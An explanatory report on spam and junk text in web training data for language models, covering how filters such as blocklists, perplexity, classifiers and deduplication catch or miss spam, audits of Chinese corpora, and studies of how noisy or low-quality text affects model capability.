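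Two other explanations are easier to dismiss. Broken text encoding in the developer's own code, which a reply in *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* blamed, would not produce the same lottery brands for unrelated users. Several people also wondered whether someone had hacked OpenAI or was paying for hidden advertising. Nothing in the reports suggests that anyone planted the phrases as advertising. Most are fragments without a web address, which would make poor advertisements, and many have been in OpenAI's vocabulary since 2024.

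A combination of causes fits the reports best. Something disrupts the model at the boundary of a tool call or a piece of data, and the model then outputs under-trained tokens. A bug in constrained sampling may well be what disrupts GPT-5.6 Luna, but it probably doesn't explain the phone assistant.

Outsiders could test part of this on gpt-oss, whose weights are public, by blocking the expected token at the end of a string and checking whether lottery slogans are among the most probable replacements. If they are, a small software fault would be enough to produce what users saw. Otherwise, the later training of the GPT-5 models would be a more likely cause.

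## How well do quality filters catch spam?

Filters remove most spam from web text, but they work much better on pages that are entirely spam than on spam injected into a legitimate page. In the best direct comparison for Chinese, selecting pages with a trained classifier cut the pollution ratio from 2.35% to 0.50%. Most filters keep or drop whole pages, so they can't remove a gambling advertisement from the bottom of an article without removing the article too.

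A hypothetical page helps show how filters differ. A local newspaper publishes a 480-word article about a bridge repair. A spammer breaks into the site and adds a 60-word footer that repeats "golden pelican slots online bonus" twelve times. The footer makes up 11% of the page's 540 words.

### Domain blocklists

The filter that takes the least computation compares a page's address with a list of unwanted sites. It doesn't need the page's text, so developers usually run it first. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji et al., 2022) describes using one such list, UT1, to tag adult pages in OSCAR. Schools use UT1 to control internet access. Its maintainer updates it two or three times a week, and its adult section had about 3.7 million entries.

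The newspaper is not on any such list, so the invented page passes. A new gambling site also passes until someone adds it.

The UT1 blocklist seems to miss most adult text. It tagged only 32,870 of the 52 million French documents in OSCAR (0.06%) as adult, whereas volunteers who read 100 French lines from an earlier release marked 5 as pornographic. Abadji and colleagues also concluded that the list performs poorly.

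The filter also tags pages it shouldn't. Of the first 100 tagged French documents, 77 were pornographic and 23 were not, including 2 from LGBT websites. A single LGBT magazine, *Têtu*, accounted for 1,063 of the tagged documents, about 3.2%. The filter tagged numerous educational pages about sex too, many of them well written.

Abadji and colleagues suppose that most of the wrongly listed addresses used to belong to adult sites. Their new, honest owners would have inherited a bad reputation, the reverse of expired-domain abuse. If the 100 documents are typical, deleting everything with the tag would remove about 7,600 French documents that aren't pornography. These are a tiny share of the French text, but most of them cover just a few subjects.

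For this reason, some developers tag adult sites without removing them. *GlotCC* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024), an open collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages, tags these sites and lets users decide whether to remove them.

### Word lists

The strictest word lists remove any page that contains a single banned word. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) includes this among the standard rules for cleaning web text. The rule deletes both the bridge article and the footer if "slots" is on the list, and keeps both if it isn't.

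A gentler version removes a page only when banned words exceed a set share of its text. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German model, reports using such a threshold so that one swear word does not remove a whole document. "Slots" makes up 2.2% of the words on the invented page. A legitimate 540-word report about a casino might use the word five times, or 0.9%, so a threshold between the two would keep the report but still delete the bridge article.

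For Chinese, Kargaran and colleagues started from the list of pornographic strings that Kudugunta and colleagues had compiled. They then went through the Chinese tokens longer than three characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary by hand and added the adult and gambling terms to the list. This is a clever use of the vocabulary, which is in effect a ready-made list of phrases that were common in a web crawl. But Kargaran and colleagues don't report how much text the extra terms removed, so we can't tell how much they helped.

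Any fixed list also goes out of date, and gambling terms do so fastest. The gambling terms from GPT-4o's vocabulary date from May 2024 or earlier.

Spam phrases made of harmless words are another problem. One gambling brand's name combines "Philippines" and "apply for a PhD". A filter has to list the whole phrase to catch it, because banning either half would also remove harmless text.

With their 2026 audit, Zhang and colleagues published a dataset that could make such lists shorter. It arranges 630,684 Chinese tokens into 92,972 trees, each with a short string at the root and longer phrases containing that string below it. If everything in a tree is spam, a filter needs to list only the root, which will also match new phrases that contain it. For example, one root is a pornographic actor's name, which appears in many longer phrases. Listing only the root doesn't work for "Philippines",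 because most phrases that contain it aren't spam.

The detector that Zhang and colleagues built in 2025 relies on search results, which can help with phrases that are too new for any word list. Looking up every phrase on every page would take far too many searches, but a developer could search once for each common phrase in a crawl and build an up-to-date list from the results.

### Rules on length, symbols and repetition

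Other rules check only a text's form. The standard ones in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* discard pages with fewer than three sentences and lines with fewer than five words. Abadji and colleagues also tagged OSCAR documents that had too many symbols and digits relative to letters. These rules remove menus, error messages and bare lists of links, but the invented page has plenty of sentences, and its footer is a long line of ordinary letters.

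OSCAR deletes short lines at the very top and bottom of a page, where menus and copyright notices usually are. Abadji and colleagues point out that this rule fails when a page ends with a long line. The gambling footer would therefore stay in the data and keep the rule from deleting any short menu lines above it.

Repetition is a better clue, because keyword stuffing depends on it. *Fanar* (2025), which describes an Arabic and English model, measured repetition by dividing the number of different words on each page by the total number of words. The developers sorted Arabic pages into ten groups by this score and read a hundred random pages from each. A cutoff of 0.2 identified a significant portion of the advertising.

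The footer alone has 5 different words out of 60, a score of 0.08, so it would easily fail this test. But if the article has 240 different words, the whole page has 245 out of 540, a score of 0.45, and passes.

Kargaran and colleagues avoid this averaging by testing each sentence separately. Their rule flags a sentence of more than 20 words if over half of them are repeats. The rule catches the footer, where 55 of the 60 words are repeats, but it would miss a footer that listed sixty different betting brands.

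### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the words in a text probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is:

(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gives every word in a text a probability of 1 in 200 has a perplexity of 200 on that text. Filters usually compute perplexity with a very small model that predicts each word from the few words before it and is trained on a clean source such as Wikipedia. Text with high perplexity is therefore unlike that source. *Fanar* removed the 5% of Arabic documents with the highest perplexity in each dataset.

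Suppose the bridge article has a perplexity of 200 and the footer 5,000. The page's perplexity is the geometric mean of the two, weighted by length, which dampens extremes. It is 200^(480/540) × 5,000^(60/540), or about 286. An unusual but legitimate article could easily score that high. A fluent affiliate review would also pass the filter, since its sentences are quite predictable.

Jansen and colleagues first trained ordinary classifiers, mostly on tweets, to detect harmful text. The best scored around 90% on their own test data, but the ones tried on real web text marked 65% to 79% of it as harmful. The group then trained a small language model on 23,702 English documents with OSCAR's adult tag. Text that this model predicts well resembles pornography, so the filter flags documents with low perplexity instead of high.

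On the English test data, this method achieved an F1 score of 99%. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are adult with the share of adult documents that the filter finds. Jansen and colleagues suggest that the method could work in 35 languages, but they measured its accuracy only in English. For the others, they give only the amount of data or the expected processing time, such as seven hours for Chinese.

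Even in English, 99% is much too high an estimate. The harmless test documents came from sources such as Wikipedia, emails and video subtitles, which are easy to tell apart from a pornographic website. On an unfamiliar web file, the model missed most of the tagged documents.

The model may have gone wrong by learning to recognize particular templates rather than pornography in general. The best perplexity cutoff was 2,906 when the group trained the model on 2,634 documents, but only 13.51 with nine times as many. Such a simple model rarely has so low a perplexity on new text, so the adult documents used to choose the cutoff probably repeated phrases from the training documents almost word for word.

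### Trained quality classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples of good and bad pages. Developers increasingly use a large language model to label those examples, because it is much cheaper than hiring people to read a million pages. This helps most in languages with few labeled examples.

*Fanar*'s developers asked a large model to rate a million Arabic documents from 0 to 5 for educational content. They then trained a small classifier on the ratings and removed the documents it scored 0 or 1, about 20% of the data. The removed documents included advertisements and adult pages that had passed the earlier filters. But the classifier was only about 70% accurate, so it probably missed other pages like these.

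*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a similar method for Hindi, with a second classifier for toxic text. The resulting collection has about 90 billion tokens. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) describes a multilingual classifier that also works on languages missing from its training data.

An education score is an indirect way to find spam. A casino advertisement scores low, but so might a love letter or a football report. A cutoff high enough to remove nearly all advertising will therefore also remove a lot of ordinary writing.

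A classifier can also have high accuracy and still be useless when most pages are bad. If 95 of 100 pages are bad, a classifier that labels every page bad is 95% accurate. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports that two Arabic classifiers had high accuracy on raw web text but an F1 score of 0, because neither correctly identified any high-quality documents.

The invented page would probably pass a classifier too. Many fast classifiers add up evidence from individual words, and the article has eight times as many words as the footer. Such a classifier would reject the page only if the average footer word counted against it more than eight times as strongly as the average article word counted in its favor.

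### Duplicate removal

Removing duplicates gets rid of pages that a link farm has published many times. The usual method, MinHash, divides each document into overlapping runs of words. The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. MinHash estimates this similarity from short fingerprints, because comparing every pair directly would take far too long.

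Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, used runs of five words and a fingerprint of 14 groups of eight numbers. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, the probability of this is:

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Duplicate removal has a 92% chance of matching two pages with a similarity of 0.8, but only a 5% chance at a similarity of 0.5. A spammer who rewrites half of each page can therefore avoid most duplicate removal.

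Suppose the same footer appears on a second hacked newspaper, below a different 480-word article. The repeated slogan produces only five different runs, so the two pages share 5 of about 965 runs, and the probability that MinHash matches them is practically zero. Removing duplicate documents also made no difference to the survival of comments planted in an experiment, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026).

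Looking for repeated passages within one website is more effective. *Fanar* detected headers, footers and other sections that recurred across a site and deleted them from all its articles. This method would remove the slogan and keep the articles if the spammer had added it to every page of the newspaper, but it would fail if the spammer had changed only one page.

Duplication can be a sign of quality as well as spam. In French text, Penedo and colleagues found that their other filters removed an above-average share of both the documents with no duplicates and those with the most. They therefore repeated some moderately duplicated documents up to ten times in the training data. This improved their models overall, but any advertisement that passed the filters and had the right number of copies would also be repeated.

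### Filtering line by line

A filter that works line by line can delete a gambling footer and keep the article. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) tested this on FineWeb, a large English training set that its developers had already filtered by web address, length and wording. GPT-4o mini labeled 328,472 lines from 20,000 documents for the study, with the neighboring lines as context.

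The model labeled 2.23% of the lines as promotional or spam and another 0.74% as offensive or inappropriate. This is one of the better estimates of what ordinary filters leave behind in English. The 2.23% figure probably overstates the amount of web spam, since a company's honest description of its own product can also be promotional. Two people checked 726 of the lines, and their agreement with the model averaged 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

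Labeling the whole web this way would be expensive, so Henriksson and colleagues trained a much smaller classifier on the labels. Most of its mistakes were marking bad lines as clean, which protects good text but lets some spam through.

*FLUX* (2026) criticizes filters that discard good text because the rest of the page is noisy, and describes a method that removes unwanted lines first. But the method then rejects any document that has lost more than 5% of its tokens. If the line filter recognized the invented footer, it would remove about 11% of the page, and the method would then reject the bridge article.

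*UltraX* (2026) uses a more forgiving method, in which a language model receives a page with numbered lines and writes short commands to delete lines or replace part of one. The instructions tell the model to remove "SEO stuffing", among other things, and to keep text when in doubt. This method suits the invented page very well and could even remove a slogan from the middle of a paragraph. The drawback is that a model has to process every page.

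### Cleaned and uncleaned Chinese text

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 audit compares two versions of ChineseWebText and two versions of the Chinese text in ROOTS, the training set for BLOOM. The ratios again cover only tokens of three or more Chinese characters.

| Version | All polluted (%) | Adult (%) | Gambling (%) | Gaming (%) | Video (%) | Anomalous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChineseWebText, full | 2.35 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 1.73 |
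| ChineseWebText, cleaner | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| ROOTS, less curated | 2.02 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.79 |
| ROOTS, public | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.16 |

The ChineseWebText comparison is more useful because the cleaner version is a subset of the full one, containing only documents that a trained classifier scored above 90% for quality. The two ROOTS versions come from different sources, so cleaning may not explain the whole difference between them.

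The cleaner version of ChineseWebText is 600 GB, or 42% of the full 1.42 TB. If long tokens are equally common in both versions, filtering kept roughly 9% of the polluted tokens, compared with 43% of the normal ones. It kept about 4% of the gambling tokens.

The classifier therefore removed most of the spam, but it also discarded more than half of the normal text. Rules and a word list had already removed the worst pages from the full version, so the 9% applies only to spam that those filters had missed.

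Adult content seems to be an exception, since its share stayed at 0.05%. The classifier may be no better at recognizing pornographic text than other text it discards.

Labeling mistakes are a more likely explanation. The audit's model labeled some harmless phrases as adult content, and a good filter would not remove those. The remaining share is so low that these mistakes could account for much of it.

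CulturaX, the cleaned combination of mC4 and OSCAR, allows a third comparison. Its developers filtered by web address, removed bad pages and deleted duplicates. Only 13.8% of the polluted tokens in mC4 also appear in CulturaX. Adult content almost vanished, but a noticeable amount of gambling content remained. This may be because most pornography is on dedicated sites that a blocklist can cover, while much gambling spam is on hacked pages. The comparison is looser than the others, partly because the audited copy of OSCAR may differ from the releases used in CulturaX.

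The five Chinese sets with pollution ratios below 1% also suggest that careful selection works, although their developers started from better sources.

### The spam that survives

The cleanest Chinese datasets tend to retain the same spam phrases. MAP-CC and SkyPile each contain more than half of the other's polluted tokens, and the overlap is similarly high among WanJuan, CCI3 and WuDao. Zhang and colleagues conclude that different filters miss the same kinds of spam.

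That is probably part of the explanation, but the labels could produce the same pattern. In the audit, 252 polluted tokens appear in at least eight of the 11 sets. They include 老司机 ("old driver"), slang for someone who shares pornography, and 威尼斯人 ("the Venetian"), a casino resort whose name gambling sites often borrow. They also include "watch online" and *Honor of Kings*, which are often not spam, so finding them in eight sets doesn't prove that eight filters failed.

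Of the 106,671 polluted tokens that the audit found, 96.4% appear in only one set. This figure exaggerates the differences between sets, because Zhang and colleagues trained a separate tokenizer for each one. The same slogan can be one token in one set and part of a longer token in another, and the two count as different. Still, a word list built from one set would probably miss many of the phrases in another.

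### Why English rules transfer badly

Many rules measure something that varies between languages. Deleting pages with an average word length below three characters would remove gibberish from an English crawl, but the same rule applied to Chinese would remove almost all the text. German words are long, so an upper limit on average word length could remove good German pages. *Fanar* gives the example of a good Arabic article that fails a common rule requiring three paragraphs of at least 200 characters, because only one of its paragraphs is that long.

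Repetition rules have a more basic problem in languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese and Thai, because a program has to work out where each word ends before it can count repeated words. Kargaran and colleagues therefore ignore their repetition warning in these languages. A Chinese version of the invented footer would pass the test that catches the English one, unless it contained a phrase on their word list.

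Penedo and colleagues instead used word-splitting programs for these languages and adjusted the cutoffs automatically. They trained 207 small models to compare ways of setting the cutoffs in nine languages, including Chinese and Thai. One method removes the same fraction of text in each language as the English rule removes in English. Another, which they chose for the repetition rules, sets the cutoff the same number of standard deviations from the average as in English.

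This second method could be too lenient where spam is common, because repetitive spam can raise the cutoff. Suppose that repeated text makes up 10% of an average English page, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the English cutoff is 20%, two standard deviations above the average. In a language where spam has raised the average to 25% and the standard deviation to 15 points, the same method gives a cutoff of 55%.

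The filters still improved the models in all nine languages, so this can't have canceled out their benefit. FineWeb2 also produced better models than earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages, though collections built by hand for a single language sometimes did better. But Penedo and colleagues chose their settings by test scores rather than by how much spam was left, and the Thai part of FineWeb2 still contained gambling pages.

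The smallest languages need a different kind of filter, because much of their junk is text in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues listed words that are common in one language and rare in others, and removed documents that contained none of them, unless the page's address pointed to the right language. In a manual check of three languages, the share of text in the correct language rose by almost 30% in some cases. The filter should also remove many lists of English keywords misfiled under these languages, but they did not measure this.

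Methods designed for Chinese don't transfer easily to English either. When Zhang and colleagues trained equally large vocabularies on Chinese and English crawls, they found 76,404 polluted tokens in Chinese and only 413 in English. The English tokens were mostly single words such as "casino", because English tokenizers split slogans at the spaces. The difference in counts is therefore weak evidence about which language has more spam. An English audit would have to count whole phrases or sentences.

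## Does training on junk make models less capable?

Some kinds of junk make a language model less capable, but others have little effect. Random text does little harm to large models trained from scratch if their training data also includes enough good text. But when researchers briefly trained a finished model further on only popular Twitter posts, its score on science questions fell by 20 percentage points, though about half of that fall also occurred when the extra training used ordinary web text. No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of real link-farm, gambling or pornographic spam on a model's abilities, so these results all come from substitutes such as random text and tweets.

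Most of the evidence uses loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. If a model gives every correct token half the probability it gave before, its loss rises by ln 2, or about 0.69.

### Unfiltered text can win in the end

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether filters help at all when computing power is unlimited. They applied five filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl pages that predate 2023.

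| Filter | Tokens kept (%) |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4 |
| Limit on repetition | 45.3 |
| English only | 28.2 |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, duplicate removal and a quality classifier) | 2.1 |

They then trained models on the full sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text many times where necessary. They measured each model's average loss on three cleaner English collections.

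A model with 15 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) did worse when trained on the full sample than on any of the first four filtered versions, and the gap showed no sign of closing. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the full sample than on any of the five filtered versions once they had trained long enough. The DCLM-Baseline filter was at a disadvantage because it left only about 14 million tokens, but the full sample still gave better results when the group raised that to 100 million.

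The sample was raw Common Crawl, so it contained real spam. But the filters also removed a lot of decent text, much of it in languages other than English. The result means that the models gained more than they lost from the discarded text as a whole, but the spam in it could still have done some harm.

Filtering also still makes sense at the amounts of compute used today. For a model with a billion parameters, unfiltered text became better than filtered text after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens, and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating to 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that raw Common Crawl would overtake text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules at about 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they cite as the best estimate for a frontier model. Their largest sample was 24,000 times smaller than the collection they extrapolate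 to, so the prediction could be far off, but it is consistent with the finding that FineWeb2's filters improved small models in all nine languages tested.

### Random strings and shuffled pages

The same group also added two kinds of artificial junk to the sample. One was made-up words, each a random string of three to eight letters. The other was extra Common Crawl pages with their words in random order. The largest amount of shuffled text they added was eight times the size of the original sample, so only about a tenth of the mixture was intact.

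Shuffled pages and random strings both hurt the 15-million-parameter model, but the gap between models trained on these mixtures and those trained on the plain sample narrowed as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, the models trained on shuffled mixtures overtook the plain-sample model after around 11 billion tokens, except for the one with the most shuffled text. Shuffled pages still contain information, since a page about France mentions Paris whatever the order of its words. A 20% dose of random strings also helped a little, which is harder to explain.

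Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to handle junk separately from good text. They illustrate this with a very simple network that can learn only r patterns. If σ₁², σ₂² and so on are the amounts of error that learning each pattern would remove, from largest to smallest, the error left over (apart from unavoidable noise) is:

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

Suppose that two useful patterns are worth 9 and 4 and a junk pattern is worth 6. A network with room for only two patterns learns the 9 and the 6 but not the useful 4. A network with room for three learns them all. A pattern is worth more if it is more common, so by this logic repetitive spam could push a rarer but useful pattern out of a small model. Real language models are much more complicated, but the experiments follow the same trend.

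### Wrong answers at random places

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 9 billion tokens of web text. They replaced some of the tokens the model had to predict with random ones, but left the text it read intact. They also extended the training so that the model saw the same number of correct tokens regardless of how many were replaced.

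When half of the training answers were wrong, loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. Peng and Jin call this increase modest, and a calculation suggests that even an ideal model would have shown most of it. The errors fall at random places, so a model can't predict which answers will be wrong. The best it can do is spread half of its probability over the whole vocabulary, which halves the probability of the correct token. That alone adds 0.69 to the loss on clean text, out of a measured increase of 0.72. So the model probably learned English almost as well as it would have from clean text, but became less confident.

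Injected spam should have a milder version of this effect. If one news article in ten ended with a gambling footer, a well-trained model would assign a probability of about 10% to such a footer at the end of an article. Its predictions in the middle of the article would hardly change.

Noise can also disrupt training. When a third of the answers were wrong, Peng and Jin had to double the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment), and when half were wrong, they had to increase it twelvefold. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random noise into clean text for models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. They found that the noise could make the loss diverge, meaning training breaks down instead of improving the model. The risk depended on the type and amount of noise and the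 size of the model.

Consistent labeling errors can do more damage than random ones. Peng and Jin tested this on image classifiers with ten categories. With half of the labels replaced at random, accuracy was 85%. When every wrong label was instead the next category on the list, so that mislabeled cats were always labeled as deer, for example, accuracy fell to 41%. But at that error rate the wrong label was as common as the right one, so the training data gave no indication of which was correct. With a third of the labels wrong, the two kinds of error gave nearly the same accuracy, 89% and 88%.

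### Popular posts and "brain rot"

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They took models that could already follow instructions and continued pretraining them on posts from Twitter (now X).

The researchers defined junk in two ways. The first was based on engagement. Junk posts had under 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while control posts had over 100 tokens and no engagement. The second was based on content. GPT-4o mini sorted posts into high quality and junk, with junk including clickbait, conspiracy theories, boasting about one's lifestyle and "spam-like repetitive phrases or promotional content". Human readers agreed with its labels 76% of the time.

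Each set had 1.22 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the trillions used in pretraining, and the models trained on it three times. Every model then had a short round of instruction tuning on 5,000 examples of requests and answers.

The table shows results for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. "Reasoning" is accuracy on grade-school science questions when the prompt asks for step-by-step thinking. "Long context" measures how well the model finds and combines information in texts of about 4,000 tokens. "Risk" is a 100-point score for complying with harmful requests, so higher is worse.

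| Text used for the extra training | Reasoning | Long context | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts with no engagement (control) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web text (C4) | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts (junk) | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Short, popular posts lowered scores the most on all three tests. But C4, a filtered English web collection, also lowered the reasoning score by 10.6 points, about half as much as the junk did. Much of the decline in reasoning therefore seems to come from retraining a finished model on any raw text. The long-context result is stronger evidence that the posts themselves do harm, because C4 lowered that score by only 3.6 points and the junk lowered it by 22.9.

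The random posts are probably the best guide to what would happen if a developer simply scraped the site. They lowered the reasoning score no more than C4 did, but they hurt long-context performance a lot.

### How the damage depends on the dose

Xing and colleagues also mixed junk and control posts in different proportions, again with Llama 3 8B.

| Junk in the mixture (%) | Reasoning, junk by engagement | Long context, junk by engagement | Reasoning, junk by content | Long context, junk by content |
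|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20 | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50 | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80 | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100 | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

Under the first definition, the damage grows with the share of junk, but is barely noticeable at 20%. Under the second, which is closer to spam, even a mixture that is 80% junk does almost no harm. This is reassuring about spam in a training set, since the rest of the set is never entirely junk.

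The results also vary a lot between models. After training on pure junk by the first definition, Llama 3 8B scored 14.9 points lower on reasoning than after training on the control posts, but three Qwen models scored only 3.9 to 6.7 points lower. In long-context tests, the smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, lost 20.2 points, and the newest, Qwen3 4B, lost 0.8. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 5 points lower than the untouched model on the harder science questions when it answered without step-by-step thinking. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of junk from that of extra training.

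The study also became known for its personality tests, in which a model chooses how to act in everyday scenarios. Llama 3 8B's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on junk, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control posts. The three Qwen models scored between 1.1 and 12.2 after training on junk, only slightly higher than after the control posts. Narcissism rose in Llama 3 8B and in two of the three Qwen models, while junk under the second definition made Llama more agreeable. These results don't support a general claim that junk gives models dark personalities.

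### What went wrong, and what helped

Most of the reasoning errors came from skipping the reasoning. After training on short, popular posts, Llama 3 8B answered without any thinking on about 75% of the questions it got wrong. The figure was 30% after training on short posts regardless of their popularity, so brevity alone doesn't explain the skipped reasoning. Popularity affected reasoning more than length did, though length had the larger effect on performance with long contexts.

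More instruction tuning repaired some of the damage. Xing and colleagues increased it from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The model still scored 17.3 points below the original on reasoning and 9 points below on long contexts, compared with gaps of 20 and 23 points in the main results. This suggests that the extra tuning fixed most of the long-context problem but little of the reasoning problem.

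They conclude that the damage is hard to repair. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they did little to test the obvious remedy, training on a large amount of good text. They gave the damaged model at most 2.4 million tokens of C4, and training on C4 had also lowered the healthy model's reasoning score.

The damaged model improved when GPT-4o mini criticized its answers and it revised them. After six rounds, it skipped thinking at close to its original rate. When it had to criticize its own answers instead, it made more errors than it did without any criticism.

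### The cost of losing good text

Junk can also do harm by taking the place of useful text. If a developer's budget covers 100 billion training tokens and 20 billion of them are spam, the model learns from only 80 billion useful ones. It would be worse than a model trained on 100 billion useful tokens even if the spam had no other effect.

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, ran experiments that allow an estimate of this cost. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on C4 and replaced some passages with random tokens. Three of their runs separate the lost text from the noise:

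| Good text (million tokens) | Random text (million tokens) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,311 | 0 | 3.506 |
| 655 | 655 | 3.656 |
| 655 | 0 | 3.627 |

The first two runs have the same total budget, and replacing half of the good text with noise raised the loss by 0.150. The third run has the same amount of good text as the second but no noise, and its loss is 0.121 higher than the first run's. So about four fifths of the increase came from having less good text, and the noise added only 0.029. The noise may have done slightly more harm than this, because the second run also had twice as many training steps as the third, which could have helped the model.

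A developer whose data contains a share s of junk has to train on 1/(1 − s) times as many tokens to cover the same amount of good text as with junk-free data. If half of the text is junk, training takes twice as long. At 20%, it takes 25% longer, and at 0.5%, the pollution ratio of the cleaner version of ChineseWebText, only 0.5% longer. The spam left in a well-filtered set therefore probably adds very little training time, but this conclusion does not extend to the raw crawls that Zhang and colleagues audited.

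This argument depends on more good text being available. In a language with little text online, such as Wolof, a developer may already be using all of it. Deleting spam then saves computing power but doesn't give the model anything new to learn from.

### Why the studies disagree

Mohri and colleagues added junk to good text and continued training for as long as it kept helping, so the junk mostly increased the amount of computation needed. With eight parts of shuffled text to one part of intact text, each pass over the intact text takes nine times as long. Guo and colleagues fixed the training budget, so the junk used up part of it and the resulting model was worse.

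Both of these studies also included good text throughout training. In the purest version of the Twitter experiment, a finished model was trained only on junk for a while, and a model's most recent training can override what it learned earlier. Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, ten times smaller. The damage to long-context performance, compared with training on the control posts, shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3, but the damage to reasoning without step-by-step thinking barely changed, from 4.6 points to 4.1.

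The kind of junk also matters. Peng and Jin measured the direction in which each training example pushes the model's parameters. The directions for correct examples had an average similarity of 0.52, on a scale where 1 is identical. Examples with random errors had a similarity of almost 0, so their effects largely canceled out. Short, popular posts are coherent and alike, so they probably push a model consistently towards short, thoughtless replies. Spam is also repetitive, so in this respect it may behave more like the posts than like random tokens.

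Finally, average loss can understate damage to particular skills. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, replacing half of the text with noise for 10,000 training steps raised the average loss from 3.627 to 3.818. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, perplexity nearly doubled, from 405 to 797, an increase of 0.68 in loss. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, accuracy fell only from 60.5% to 58.5%, where guessing would score 50%. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) also found that random noise raised loss by much less than its share of the data, and warned that performance on tasks could still suffer.

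Task scores can also exaggerate how much a model has forgotten. Before the final instruction tuning in the Twitter study, the model trained on junk posts scored 29.6 on the long-context test, and the model trained on control posts scored 80.7. After only 5,000 examples of instruction tuning, the scores were 71.8 and 90.9. More than half of the gap apparently came from a failure to follow instructions.

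### Training models to tolerate noise

Guo and colleagues tried to make models less sensitive to noise before they encounter any. Their method starts with a brief warm-up on sequences generated by 1,000 small recurrent neural networks, an older kind of sequence model. The networks' parameters are random, so their output looks like noise, but each token depends on the ones before it.

The warm-up for a model with a billion parameters used 65 million tokens. When 15% of the later training text was noise, the model needed 49% less of that text to reach the same loss as a model without the warm-up.

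The warm-up also helped models trained on clean text, so part of that benefit is unrelated to noise. In the 160-million-parameter model, replacing half of the text with noise raised the loss by 0.191 without the warm-up and by 0.158 with it, so the warm-up removed about a sixth of the increase. In runs twice as long, it removed only about 7%.

The researchers also looked at attention, the mechanism that sets how much a model uses each earlier token for a prediction. Models without the warm-up increasingly used noisy tokens to predict other noisy tokens. Models with the warm-up did this more at first, but soon did it less, mainly in their later layers. Sequences that copied only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples gave almost none of the benefit, so longer patterns seem to matter.

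### What real spam might do

Guo and colleagues came closest to testing real spam when they tried the warm-up on natural web text. They used another language model to score documents from FineWeb by how hard they were to predict, and compared the hardest third with the easiest. The hardest third contained more advertising, directory listings and boilerplate written for search engines. One example is a booking page for a casino in Sheffield followed by unrelated text in several languages. The warm-up helped more on this third, but the experiment didn't measure how much harm the spam did. Sorting by difficulty would also tend to put repetitive spam, such as a slogan repeated fifty times, among the easy documents.

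The Twitter posts are also an imperfect stand-in for web spam. A keyword-stuffed page from a link farm is long and has no likes, so by the first definition it resembles the control posts more than the junk. The second definition mentions spam, but Xing and colleagues did not test spam separately from the other kinds of junk.

A page of gambling slogans is easy to recognize after a few words, and it rarely contains claims about science or history that could teach a model errors. Such pages should therefore do little harm to a large model beyond wasting some of its training, as long as the training data also includes plenty of good text. A small model trained mostly on unfiltered Chinese text could be harmed more, because it has less capacity for useless patterns.

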